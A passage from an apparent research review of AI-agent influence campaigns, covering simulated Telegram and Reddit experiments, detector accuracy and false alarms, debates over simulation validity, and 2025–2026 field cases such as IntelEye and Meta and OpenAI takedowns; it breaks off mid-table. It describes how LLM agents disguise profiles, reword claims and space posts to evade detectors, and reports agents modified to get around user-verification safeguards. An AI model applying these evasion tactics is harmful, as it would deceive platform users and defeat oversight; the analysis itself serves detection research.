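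The quieter campaign also published three-quarters fewer messages, and the experiment cannot show whether so few would still reach enough people to matter.

Detectors also differ in which communities they wrongly flag. The meaning detector wrongly flagged no Israeli channels in the quiet campaign described earlier. But during the war, at the cutoff that caught 80% of campaign channels, the detector for words and phrases wrongly flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels, compared with 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. The Israeli figure is rough because the sample is so small, but a platform still can't assume that one detector treats groups fairly because another did.

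### Bots with disguised profiles on Reddit

The *TeleTwin* detectors look for channels that act alike, whereas those tested in *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) mostly classify accounts as human or automated. The test data combined the recorded activity of 1,907 real Reddit users with that of 1,000 simulated bots that used GPT-4o mini. The bots were meant to spread disinformation about Ukraine, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and US politics in six news forums, while also discussing other news to conceal this.

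The researchers tried to defeat three kinds of detector. They based the bots' profile figures, such as the number of posts and comments, on those of real users. The model chose which posts to answer and based each comment on its context. The bots posted only in a simulation, not on Reddit.

Qiao and colleagues then trained and tested 11 existing methods on these accounts and on five older datasets. The table compares the results on these accounts with those on TwiBot-20, a set of hand-labelled Twitter accounts.

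| Signal used | Number of methods | Accuracy on TwiBot-20 | Accuracy on the simulated bots | F1 on the simulated bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile figures | 4 | 80–86% | 71–78% | 0.69–0.75 |
| Text | 1 | 71% | 51% | 0.50 |
| Profile figures and text | 1 | 85% | 68% | 0.31 |
| Connections, all of one type | 2 | 77–83% | 73–80% | 0.51–0.73 |
| Connections of several types | 3 | 85–87% | 82–90% | 0.76–0.87 |

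The text detector was right 51% of the time, whereas calling every account human would have been right 66% of the time. A detector that used both text and profile figures barely beat that 66%. Language models that read the posts did little better. GPT-4 Turbo was right 39% of the time without examples and 71% with five.

Methods that also used the network of replies, and so learned about an account partly from the accounts it is connected to, did best. Qiao and colleagues conclude that methods that work on traditional bots do worse on the simulated bots, which is true of nine of the 11 methods. The other two, which both distinguished several types of connection, did slightly better on the simulated bots than on TwiBot-20.

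Part of that success comes from the design of the experiment. The human comments were recorded before the bots existed, so no person could reply to a bot. The bots replied to both people and other bots, and this one-sided pattern made them easier to detect.

Qiao and colleagues recognised the problem and reversed some connections at random to imitate human replies. The two best methods became less accurate at first, then improved again as the reversed connections formed a new pattern. In samples from three older datasets, connections from people to bots, such as replies, made up 0%, 2.4% and 14.7% of the total. A lack of human replies can therefore help identify bots, but bots that hold convincing conversations will probably attract more replies.

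#### A later detector for the same bots

In *TRACE-Bot*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a new detector on the same dataset. It combines each account's profile, its sequence of actions and estimates of whether a machine wrote each post. It classified 97.5% of the test accounts correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. Of the 13 earlier methods and variants they tested, ten scored below 70%, and the best reached 97.0%.

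The researchers also tested each kind of evidence alone:

| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Profile | 99.0% |
| Estimates of machine writing | 79.5% |
| Sequence of actions | 55.0% |
| All three | 97.5% |

The bots were therefore easiest to recognise by their disguised profiles. Qiao and colleagues had reached only 78% with profile figures, perhaps because their detector, unlike the newer one, did not use profile text. But like detectors trained on one state's operations, the newer detector may have learned too narrow a pattern, in this case how one research team generated its fake profiles.

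The two studies also report different results for BotRGCN, an older method that uses connections between accounts. Its accuracy was 89.9% in the first study, while three variants scored between 57% and 69% in the second. The studies used different inputs and different proportions of bots in testing, so a single accuracy figure means little without those details. Wang and colleagues' description of the dataset appears to swap the numbers of humans and bots. If only the labels were swapped, accuracy would be unaffected, but precision and recall would describe the wrong group.

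### Detection inside a fully simulated network

In both of these tests, fake accounts had to blend in with real people's posts. *TeleTwin* also includes a simulated Telegram network in which the ordinary channels are agents too. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model runs 100 channels based on real ones, while 20 state-affiliated channels replay their actual messages.

The researchers set up the agents with data from March to May 2025 and compared their behaviour with real events from June to August. The agents' daily number of messages about the Gaza and Iran conflicts correlated with the real figures at 0.86, compared with 0.64 for a statistical model that posted more when state-affiliated channels did. But the agents responded less strongly than the real channels when a war began, which their instructions did not mention. On its first day, their messages about the conflicts rose to 2.2 times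 the previous week's median, while those of the real channels rose to 10.6 times. A classifier could also separate simulated posts from real ones with an AUC of 0.96.

The researchers then added ten campaign channels to this network. One campaign reworded its claims four times a day, as in the earlier test where the meaning detector had been perfect, but here that detector's AUC was 0.61 in one run and 0.58 in another. The detector that compared words and phrases scored 0.63 and 0.60, and the other three did no better than chance. Across all the campaigns in the simulated network, a cutoff that caught eight of the ten campaign channels also flagged between 62 and 72 of the 120 other channels.

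The decline was partly because the campaign channels published about 45 ordinary posts a day instead of ten, so campaign messages made up a smaller share of their output. A larger problem was that the simulated channels resembled one another even without a campaign. Their median score on the meaning detector was then 6.1, about 40 times the real channels' 0.14. All the agents used the same model and reacted to the same news, so they looked coordinated even when they were not.

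The simulation also showed how a successful campaign can make organic accounts look suspicious. When some agents could see the campaign's posts, between 10 and 15 organic channels in each run repeated its claims in their own words, compared with none when the campaign was hidden from them. In each run where the campaign was reworded and visible to others, the meaning detector flagged roughly 65 organic channels, 11 of which had repeated a claim in this way. Their posts resembled the campaign's because they had picked up its message, and the detector could not use similarity alone to identify who had started it.

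### What each experiment varied and left out

No campaign in these experiments changed its behaviour after a detector flagged it. Where the accounts were hard to find, the researchers had designed the concealment in advance.

| Experiment | Varied | Measured | Left out | Attempt to avoid detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlando and colleagues | What agents knew about teammates, and whether they deliberated | Coordination, hashtag use and audience response | A detector and larger groups | None |
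| IO Factory | Whether a campaign was present, and which beliefs it targeted | Belief change, encounters and reach | A detector and real audiences | None tested |
| *TeleTwin* | Wording, timing, links, size and volume | Five detectors and their false alarms | Long account histories | Researchers chose the wording, timing and volume |
| Qiao and colleagues | Detection method and dataset | Accuracy and F1 | Human replies to the bots | Researchers designed disguises for profiles, text and replies |

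## How far simulation results apply to real platforms

A simulated campaign might support separate claims that AI agents can coordinate, avoid detection, reach people and change minds. It can show less when more of its parts are substitutes for something real. The simulated voters, feeds and opinions are substitutes, but the campaign agents are not, since an operator could run the same model with the same instructions on a real platform.

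| Claim | What the simulation has to imitate | Can a simulation test it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can coordinate | Very little | Yes, for the model and instructions used |
| Agents can avoid detection | Ordinary users and the platform's detectors | Partly, because recorded posts can supply the ordinary users but platforms keep their detectors private |
| Agents can reach people | Feeds, audiences and account removals | No |
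| Agents can change minds | People | No |

Orlando and colleagues provide good evidence that agents can coordinate, since one clear example is enough to show this. They also found that the agents' strategies closely resembled those of real influence operations, but the agents may have learned those strategies from their training data. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) point out in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* that language models have been trained on scientific literature, so behaviour that seems to emerge in a simulation may just reproduce published findings. The experiment shows that agents can use these tactics, but not that they would have invented them.

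### Audiences made of language models

Orlando and colleagues used one model for both the campaign and its audience, and they list this as a limitation. A model may be unusually receptive to posts it could have written itself. *IO Factory* also used a single model to write the campaign's posts, act as the civilians and judge how persuasive each post was. It says that such judgements are not ground truth and that future work should compare them with human ratings.

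The size of the belief change in *IO Factory* also depends on numbers the researchers chose. If they had doubled λ, the rate at which a belief can move, every encounter would have moved beliefs twice as far, and a lift of 0.13 would have become roughly 0.26 with the same posts. The belief-update rule also appears to exclude backlash. If none of its weights is negative, a post can move a civilian only in the direction it argues for, whereas a real reader who finds a message manipulative may turn against it.

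*IO Factory* states that its results "do not estimate real-world persuasion or operational effectiveness", and that any claim about the outside world would need calibration and comparison with real observations. Its lift figures show that the software can trace a change in belief back to particular posts, but they do not predict how a campaign would affect voters.

### Simplified feeds and free accounts

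Simulated campaigns also reach an audience more easily than real ones. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, a fifth of all accounts belonged to the campaign and every feed included posts from randomly chosen accounts, so users were likely to see its posts. By contrast, Russian posts were a tiny part of the average feed that Eady and colleagues studied.

*IO Factory* had one campaign agent for every ten civilians. Its two campaigns promoted different ideas but reached the same share of civilians, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points across 13 runs. This consistency suggests that the simulated platform's set-up determined reach much more than the messages did. *TeleTwin* does not model subscribers or views, so it cannot measure reach.

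These simulations have no security team removing accounts, and replacing an account costs nothing. *IO Factory* leaves platform moderation to future work. Its campaign agents spend three stages preparing before they publish anything, which would be risky on a real platform because accounts could be removed during that time. An operator who started with 1,000 accounts and lost 5% of the remaining ones each week would have about 540 left after 12 weeks of preparation. Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos 5.1 included account bans, but a language model played the audience there too.

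### Few runs, one model and one prompt

Orlando and colleagues list further limits: 50 agents, three runs of each condition, one hashtag and an environment modelled only on X. The small group matters most for their finding that knowing one's teammates worked nearly as well as deliberating with them. Ten agents can have at most 90 one-way links among themselves, and each condition produced about 80, so any further benefit from deliberation would have been hard to see. A larger group might show a clear difference.

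More runs would help, but they are slow. Each step of the simulation took about an hour, so a run of 50 steps took about two days. Co-resharing rose when agents knew their teammates, but by less than the reported standard deviations. If those standard deviations measure variation between runs, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size would require about 36 runs of each condition. Running all 72 on one machine would take about 150 days.

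Simulation results may also depend on details that seem trivial. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or betray the other. Every agent was described as a strategic player who wanted to maximise its own payoff, and the researchers changed only the layout of that description. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, their cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower with a bulleted description than with a paragraph of prose. Two of the four researchers also worked on the simulation by Orlando and colleagues.

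| Model | Approximate gap in cooperation caused by persona layout |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 point |

A team that tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that layout does not matter. Other changes had much less effect. For instance, presenting the game's history differently mostly changed cooperation by less than 10 points.

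Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation. Doubling the feed from five posts to ten raised the share of interactions between like-minded agents from 54.2% to 56.8%. The effect is small, but it came from changing a setting that many researchers would choose for convenience. The two experiments show that three runs with one model and one set of prompts cannot establish how fragile the results of Orlando and colleagues are. The experiments don't measure that fragility themselves, because neither involved an influence campaign.

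*TeleTwin* found similar problems while tuning its simulated Telegram channels. Small changes to the prompt moved the share of forwarded messages between 2% and 24%, compared with a real figure of about 10%. The researchers eventually took the forwarding rate from real data and let the model choose only which messages to forward.

### The dispute over validity

Social scientists simulated societies long before language models existed, usually with agents that followed a few simple rules. Critics said that these simulations reflected their designers' assumptions and that nobody had checked them against the real world. Language models make the agents sound much more human, but Larooij and Törnberg argue that using them may make simulations harder to check, because nobody can fully explain why a model gives a particular answer and the same input can produce different outputs.

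*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), an earlier version of Larooij and Törnberg's review, examined how researchers had validated 35 such simulations. Twenty-two studies used subjective checks as their only main method, such as asking whether the agents' behaviour seemed believable, and 15 of those used no other kind of check. Most of the 35 studies drew their conclusions from a single run.

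Their strongest criticism, which also applies to studies that used real data, is that many simulations of social media lack evidence of operational validity, meaning output accurate enough for the simulation's intended purpose. These simulations are meant to test how an algorithm affects users, but their designers validate them by checking whether the posts read like real ones. An algorithm's effect depends on when users respond and to whom, so realistic posts are little evidence that a simulation reproduces that effect. Likewise, a simulation of an influence campaign needs an audience that reshares and ignores posts as people do.

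Larooij and Törnberg recognise that a very simple model can also be useful as a thought experiment, even if it represents no real place accurately. The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is a famous example. They doubt that language models suit this purpose, because a thought experiment explains something only when its workings are easy to follow. Their doubt seems too strong for Orlando and colleagues' simple finding that agents promoting the same candidate end up resharing one another. A reader can see why that would happen without understanding the language model's internal workings.

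Defenders of the method think its problems can be solved. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) identify five: too little variety, bias, excessive agreeableness, human-like results produced by non-human mechanisms, and poor performance in unfamiliar situations. Their paper first appeared in the same month as the critical review, so it is not a direct reply. They recommend simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives.

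In some studies, language models have predicted people's responses well. After an adjustment for measurement error, GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average effects across 70 experiments with representative samples of Americans. In another study, researchers interviewed 1,052 people for one to two hours each and gave the transcripts to a model. The model predicted participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as their own answers from two weeks earlier.

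Both tests show that models can predict a good deal about how people answer researchers' questions. In an influence campaign, however, people see one another's posts and react over weeks, so small errors in a simulation can accumulate. Simulated audiences also usually have short profiles, which contain far less information than a long interview. Anthis and colleagues say that accuracy is hard to guarantee in unfamiliar situations, and a campaign by an AI swarm is such a situation.

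Ye and colleagues propose that stronger claims should require stronger checks. An exploratory study should at least show that its result does not depend on one prompt or one model. A study that explains why something happens needs to vary more of its design, and one that recommends a policy needs the most thorough testing. They answer the objection that all research methods are sensitive to design choices by pointing out that other fields have standard ways to check for this. By this standard, Orlando and colleagues have a promising exploratory result, but it would be premature to base platform rules on the small differences they found between conditions.

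### Simulated people compared with real ones

*Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) compared how language models and people respond to false claims. It used three surveys in which people rated how accurate the claims were and how willing they would be to share them. The researchers gave language models each respondent's profile, including demographics, attitudes and information about the people the respondent talked to, and asked them to answer as that person.

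The simulated answers broadly resembled the human ones, but the relationships between them were much too strong. The table shows the results with the study's original prompt, averaged across models. A correlation of 1 would mean that people who believed a claim more were always more willing to share it. "Variation explained" is the proportion of the differences in willingness to share that a statistical model could predict from the profiles.

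| Survey | People | Belief–sharing correlation, human | Belief–sharing correlation, simulated | Variation explained, human | Variation explained, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, US | 486 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 19% | 86% |
| Climate, US | 377 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 21% | 75% |
| Pandemic politics, South Korea | 708 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 4% | 58% |

Real people sometimes share a claim they doubt, perhaps because it is funny or signals which side they are on. They also believe things they never share. Sharing and belief matched much more closely in simulated people, so a simulation that treats sharing as a sign of belief could look more accurate than it is. Real people are also far less predictable from their profiles, so a campaign aimed at a certain type of person would probably work less reliably on them than on simulated targets.

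The models also made little use of information about respondents' social contacts. For real people, both attitudes and personal networks helped to predict belief and sharing, but in the simulated answers, removing the network information made little or no difference. This is a serious weakness for studying influence campaigns, which try to spread messages from person to person. However, the study used questionnaires, so it doesn't show how the models would behave in a live simulation where they could see their contacts' posts.

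Simulated people also tend to be too similar to one another. Anthis and colleagues describe a game in which each player asks for between 11 and 20 points. Players receive what they ask for, plus a bonus of 20 if they ask for exactly one less than their opponent. Language models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely, with a median of 17. Larooij and Törnberg discuss another experiment, which tested whether an early like or dislike on a comment led others to follow. Agents followed the crowd more than people did. That experiment ran on OASIS, the simulation software that *IO Factory* also uses for its platform, though the effect probably comes more from the models than from the software.

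*TeleTwin* found the same tendency in groups of channels. At least four channels forwarded the same message in 3.2% of simulated forwarding chains, compared with 1.1% of real ones. During tuning, 52% of the simulated messages in one test period were about the Gaza and Iran conflicts, compared with 19% of the real ones. Giving each agent more representative examples of its channel's posts lowered the simulated share only to 40%. A simulated audience that concentrates on the same few subjects may spread a campaign's message more easily than a real audience would, and it also makes the campaign's accounts harder to detect.

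### Agents that try to hide

In Orlando and colleagues' simulation, agents became more alike as they became better organised. That would make them easier to detect, but the simulation did not penalise repetition. Agents that also had to avoid a detector might reshare fewer of their teammates' posts, divide up the arguments or post less often. *TeleTwin* found that some of these tactics worked when researchers imposed them, but it did not test whether agents would discover them on their own.

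Agents could probably learn to evade detectors that researchers have published, because an operator can run these detectors privately and see the results immediately. Account removals give slower and vaguer feedback, so agents might become very good at evading those detectors and still lose their accounts.

Hiding coordination also makes it harder to promote content. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, the condition with the most similar campaign agents also had the most reshares from organic agents. If the campaign agents had avoided one another's posts, they would have lost some of that amplification. Agents that use the same model may also struggle to differ enough from one another to avoid detection. Each ordinary agent in *TeleTwin* imitated a different real channel, yet together the agents looked far more coordinated than the real channels did. But they weren't trying to differ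 from one another, and agents that try to might do better.

The existing experiments cannot show which of these effects is stronger, so it would be a mistake to rely on similarity between accounts when planning defences against agents that have information about attempts to detect them.

### Reasons to simulate anyway

Real campaigns have genuine accounts and audiences, but nobody has a complete list of the accounts involved. When researchers plant a campaign themselves, they know every account in it and can count exactly how many a detector finds.

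A simulation can also run the same population with and without a campaign, as *IO Factory* does, which is impossible with a real election. This comparison isolates the campaign's effect within the simulation, even if the size of the effect would differ among people.

Unlike the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit, simulations do not deceive real users. *TeleTwin* included further precautions. Its campaigns spread rumours about invented organisations, its links led to reserved web addresses that no one can register, and the researchers never posted anything on Telegram. They published the detectors' code and the list of campaign channels but withheld the campaign texts and prompts. These precautions matter even when no user sees the posts, because a simulation can still help an operator rehearse a real campaign.

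### What an informative test would look like

To test whether agents can avoid detection, researchers would first set the detectors and their cutoffs using data that contains none of the test campaigns. *TeleTwin* reported false alarms at the cutoff that caught 80% of campaign channels. That is a fair way to compare detectors, but a real investigator would need to know which channels belonged to the campaign to choose this cutoff. With a cutoff set in advance, researchers would have to report both how many campaign accounts they caught and how many ordinary users they wrongly flagged.

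Researchers should take the ordinary accounts from real data wherever possible. But recorded accounts cannot respond to a campaign, which is why the bot experiment by Qiao and colleagues lacked human replies. Simulated accounts can respond, but they may all look coordinated. Researchers who need simulated accounts should first run the detectors with no campaign present and check that the scores match those of real accounts. Using several models might make the simulated accounts more varied.

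The campaign agents would then need a reason to adapt. Researchers could give one group only a message to promote, instruct a second to avoid detection as well, and tell a third, after a realistic delay, which of its accounts the detector had flagged. They could try a different detector on the third group to see whether the agents had learned to hide in general or only to evade the first detector. They would also need to record how much each group posted and how far its posts spread, since a campaign that posts almost nothing is easy to hide. Repeating the test with different models and reworded prompts would show whether the result depended on either.

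Measuring false alarms takes many more accounts than most studies include. If a detector wrongly flags none of n independent accounts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, using the usual 95% limit. For the 195 real channels in *TeleTwin*, that limit is 1.5%, or up to 15,000 wrongly flagged accounts on a platform with a million ordinary ones. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 ordinary accounts with no false alarms. They would need a similar number from each political or language community to show that the rate is that low in every one. In one test, a detector flagged none of eight Israeli channels, but the true rate for that group could still be about 31%.

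*TeleTwin* comes closest to this design, but its campaigns did not adapt, and their channels had only two weeks of history, whereas real operations often use older accounts. Outside researchers could fix both problems, but they cannot add the device and sign-up records that platforms use. A platform could run the same test with those records and publish its false-alarm rates without revealing its cutoffs.

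## Campaigns found in the field, 2025 and 2026

Operators of real campaigns face security teams, indifferent audiences and the price of new accounts, most of which the simulations leave out. Since early 2025, AI companies, Meta and news organisations have published enough cases to show how some operators use AI under these conditions. But the public record is uneven. Meta can count the accounts it removed and their followers, but it rarely explains which clue led to them and can't always tell how much of the work a model did.

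In the influence-for-hire service that Anthropic found in 2025, a model chose individual actions for fake accounts while people controlled the campaign. Some reports from 2026 describe agents doing much more.

### Agents on Chinese open-weight models

On 18 September 2026, The New York Times published an investigation into campaigns by groups in Iran, China and Israel that used agents built on Chinese open-weight models. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, *NYT*, hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with material about politics and current events. The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026) adds that the agents coordinated their messages and interactions.

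The human role is less clear. US officials told the Times that people had modified the models so that the agents would get around safeguards meant to verify users. The Jerusalem Post describes agents handling every stage of a campaign, but The Express Tribune describes them handling nearly the entire process. The difference matters because a swarm, as Schroeder and colleagues define it, needs little human oversight, and people may still have chosen the targets and the message.

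US intelligence agencies, technology companies and security researchers traced the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to state-backed groups, and the Israeli ones to two private firms. The Express Tribune does not report which signals led investigators to the accounts, so its coverage is poor evidence for or against any detection method. It reports nearly 80,000 followers for the Iranian campaign but gives no count for the Chinese one.

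The investigation described the campaigns as relatively crude, but significant because publicly available models had automated work that used to take many people. Kyle Crichton, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told the Times that agents can also "blend in and look more like a human user". These campaigns are weak evidence for that claim because they were crude and investigators caught them, though it may be true of agents in general.

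### IntelEye and its 10,000 accounts

One of the two Israeli firms was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. Its agents ran on DeepSeek and posted about Israel's upcoming elections, some supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and some opposing him.

IntelEye denies that this was an influence campaign. Its co-founder Maor Sellek told the Times that the company was doing defensive research to understand how people could misuse models with weak safeguards and to get better at detecting such misuse. He said that the company had bought 10,000 accounts and given them to agents, but that only about 1,000 of them worked. The agents left comments to boost engagement with other posts and, according to Sellek, were not very successful.

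Posting on both sides fits an experiment better than a campaign for one candidate. But an operation meant to gain followers in both camps, or to deepen the quarrel between them, would do the same. A dated test plan or an advance warning to the platforms would support the company's account. Whatever the purpose, people discussing a real election read comments from invented users, as Reddit users did in the University of Zurich's experiment.

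The account numbers are informative even if the denial is true. Campaign agents in the simulations could replace an account at no cost, while IntelEye ended up with one working account for every ten it bought. What happened to the other 9,000 is unclear. If platforms blocked them, the loss is good evidence that sign-up and device checks still work against agents. If the sellers supplied dead accounts, it shows only that the market is unreliable.

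### Whether Meta removed the same Iranian accounts

A month before the Times investigation, Meta reported removing 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts that people in Iran had used to reach Americans. The details Meta gave closely match those of the Iranian campaign the Times described.

| | The Times investigation, according to The Express Tribune | Meta's report |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | Nearly 80,000 | About 79,400 on Instagram |
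| Personas | Ordinary Americans in major cities | Activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta |
| Tactics | Popular memes; tagging journalists and politicians | Civic meme accounts; tagging journalists and politicians |
| Politics | Critical of the Republican Party | Anti-Republican, with posts on immigration and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict |
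| Part played by AI | Agents did most of the work | Some of the content was AI-generated |

They are very probably the same network, although neither Meta nor The Express Tribune connects them. Only the last row conflicts, because Meta never describes the accounts as agent-run. Elsewhere in the report, Meta says it has not yet seen threat actors use agentic AI "extensively at scale".

Both descriptions could be accurate. Meta sees what an account does on its platforms, but if the agents ran on a private copy of an open-weight model, no AI provider had logs that could show who was making the decisions. Intelligence agencies may have had other evidence. The Times's description of highly automated campaigns may also fit some of them better than others. A few people could run 35 accounts by hand, so the size of this network doesn't show whether agents ran it.

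Meta found the network through an internal investigation, even though the operators connected only through US and Canadian addresses. If agents did run the network, the case partly supports Meta's argument, because it suggests that Meta's methods can catch agents without recognising them as agents. But if Meta can't recognise agents, its statement that they are not yet common is weaker evidence than it seems.

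The 31 Instagram accounts had many followers for such a small network, at least 2,560 each on average. The true average may be higher because Meta counts a follower of several accounts only once. People may have followed the accounts for the memes and ignored the politics, and Meta does not report how many of the followers were genuine.

### Generative AI in every network Meta described

Meta identified some form of generative AI in every influence network described in its August 2026 report. A year earlier, it had considered AI-generated content an occasional tactic of the best-funded operators. The uses ranged from a single profile photo to automated production of text, images and video.

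Every network in the report used AI, so there is no comparison group to show whether AI helped a network last longer or attract more people. The networks used AI in different ways, and the one with the most elaborate use did not attract the largest audience.

| Network | What AI did | Advertising | Followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel-based, for hire | Wrote comments automatically | $100 | 32,500 on Facebook, 248,000 on Instagram |
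| France and Spain, probably for Russian clients | Not specified | $21,400 | 184,200 on Facebook, 5,400 on Instagram |
| Iran, aimed at Azerbaijan | Made images and videos with invented characters | None reported | 23,600 on Facebook, 77,200 on Instagram |
| Russia, the International Burke Institute | Made photographs, videos, biographies and research articles for its personas | $6,400 | 200 on Facebook, 200 on Instagram |
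| Ukraine and Bulgaria | Wrote articles for false news sites | None reported | 500 on Instagram |

The Burke Institute had the most complete personas. Its supposed analysts and journalists appeared in AI-made videos, and it published a "sovereignty index" that purported to measure each country's independence. By the time Meta removed it, it had spent about $16 on advertising per follower. Its ads could also reach people who didn't follow it, so its audience was larger than its roughly 400 followers, but the personas did not attract a following on Facebook or Instagram. Paganini (2026) covers OpenAI's removal of the operators' ChatGPT accounts in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*.

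The network with the largest Instagram following was the most automated. Its operators in Israel created pages and accounts posing as local news outlets, religious groups and activists in several countries, including France, Togo and Australia. They connected a model to clusters of fake accounts that wrote relevant comments under the main accounts' posts to make the posts look popular and reach more people. They called this arrangement "Mother-Child". Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts, and concluded that the operators probably worked for several clients.

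This network was probably not IntelEye's, despite the similar number of accounts. Meta's list of its target countries does not include Israel.

People still chose the clients' messages and built the brands, and the model's documented use was to adapt comments to the posts they appeared under. This defeats a search for copied text, but the supporting accounts still have to keep commenting on the same few main accounts. An investigator can build a similarity network from the accounts each user comments on, just as from reshared posts, and the supporting accounts will cluster together. Meta found the operation while investigating suspicious activity in the region. It describes the supporting accounts as unsophisticated but does not say whether it used this commenting pattern.

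The Ukrainian and Bulgarian network shows that operators can improve one part of a campaign while neglecting another. It used a language model to write original articles for its websites, and fake journalist profiles to make the bylines look real. But one group of its accounts then posted identical text in very quick succession, which the oldest kinds of detector can find.

### Planted articles and false fronts

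OpenAI's October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, describes a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one aimed at online publications. Both relied less on networks of accounts. People did most of the work in each and used ChatGPT to make parts of it easier.

The Russian operators set up the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. They recruited local people to do research. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that these employees apparently did not know who they were working for, and that they, rather than a model, seem to have produced much of what the center published. The operators used ChatGPT to produce material including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. The campaign mainly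 tried to damage Ukraine's reputation, though some of it seemed designed to affect politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

Some of the false claims spread widely enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them. A denial shows that a claim reached someone in government, but not how many people believed it. For most influence campaigns, there isn't even this much evidence of reach.

The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and used their names to offer real editors articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets, counting republished copies. A small Florida newspaper ran a column by one of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", warning Americans about the war. Mina (2026), in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, found similar articles under that name in Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor.

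ChatGPT improved the articles and wrote the messages to editors. It also produced batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which allows a rare comparison between articles and comments from the same campaign. The comments drew few likes, replies or views. One of the outlets that ran the articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. OpenAI did not measure how many people read any one article, but a real publication gave the operation access to an audience that its own accounts never built.

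Planted articles also avoid most of the detection methods that researchers have developed for social media. Similarity networks identify accounts that repeatedly do the same things, but seven bylines spread over a dozen outlets leave little to compare, and no social media company controls the sites where the articles appeared. The operation also did not need a model's speed. A hundred articles over the fifteen months from July 2025 to October 2026 is about one per invented journalist per month, and many freelance writers produce more.

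The editors were best placed to stop it. A search for Hoskins would have turned up other articles under the same name, which makes a writer look more credible. A video call might have helped, although the Burke Institute's personas show that an invented writer can now appear on video, at least in recordings.

OpenAI says both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Secondary Infektion and Spamouflage had already planted documents on outside websites, and the Internet Research Agency had invented journalists. AI seems to have made this work cheaper and improved its English without changing the method.

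### AI in the back office

Both groups of operators also used ChatGPT for internal reports. The Russians used it to update their bosses, and Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that these updates shed light on campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia. The posts alone had not been enough to link those campaigns to Russia.

AI companies made similar connections earlier. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) covers an operation that wrote both tweets and web articles. An OpenAI investigator said that without seeing how the operators used AI, "we would not have been able to make the connection" between the two.

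Anthropic's September 2026 report adds similar cases, two of which DiResta highlights. Propagandists working for the Iranian state used Claude to write guiding principles for their campaigns and help organise the Supreme Leader's funeral, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to produce articles in bulk. Bezhan reports in *Anthropic Disrupts Iran’s Use Of Claude To Spread Propaganda, Spy On Dissidents* that Anthropic also stopped Iranian attempts to use its models to spy on ethnic minorities and dissidents.

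Writing doctrine is a form of planning, but people then had to carry out that doctrine, so it affects detection much less than an agent that decides what each account does next. DiResta argues that generative AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns. The back-office cases are good evidence of greater quantity, since drafting and reporting take up much of an operator's day.

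The operators in the influence cases in Anthropic's report used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, not the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's test, in which a version of Mythos 5.1 ran a simulated campaign for several weeks, therefore measured a stronger system than its investigators had found in any real influence operation. Field evidence will probably always lag behind laboratory evidence, because operators have to adopt a model, run a campaign for a while and get caught before anyone can write about it.

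### Leaked plans: GoLaxy

Leaked documents can reveal an operator that no detector has caught. In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University studied leaked internal documents from GoLaxy, the Chinese company whose profiling system Kunst and colleagues cite in their work on cyborg propaganda. The company appeared to be using generative AI to mine social media profiles and write content for operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025).

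*The GoLaxy Revelations* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025) is a podcast discussion of the GoLaxy papers. Lawfare's description of the podcast mentions a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates resilient personas. If the system works as described, it has two of the abilities that concern investigators. A model could use each target's profile to adapt its tone to that person, and a resilient persona should survive more scrutiny than a bare account with a stolen photograph.

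The documents are strong evidence of intent, because they show that somebody designed a system for personalised propaganda and linked it to real political targets. They are weaker evidence of how well it worked, because a company has reasons to exaggerate in papers that clients or managers may read, as the Chinese user of ChatGPT may have done in progress reports. They also cover an operation against the Hong Kong protests of 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so a modern language model may not have done everything they describe. With a list of the accounts the system controlled, platforms could check how those accounts behaved and how long they lasted.

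### Which abilities the cases document

The published accounts support some of the predictions about AI agents much better than others.

| Case | Planning | Tone | Several platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
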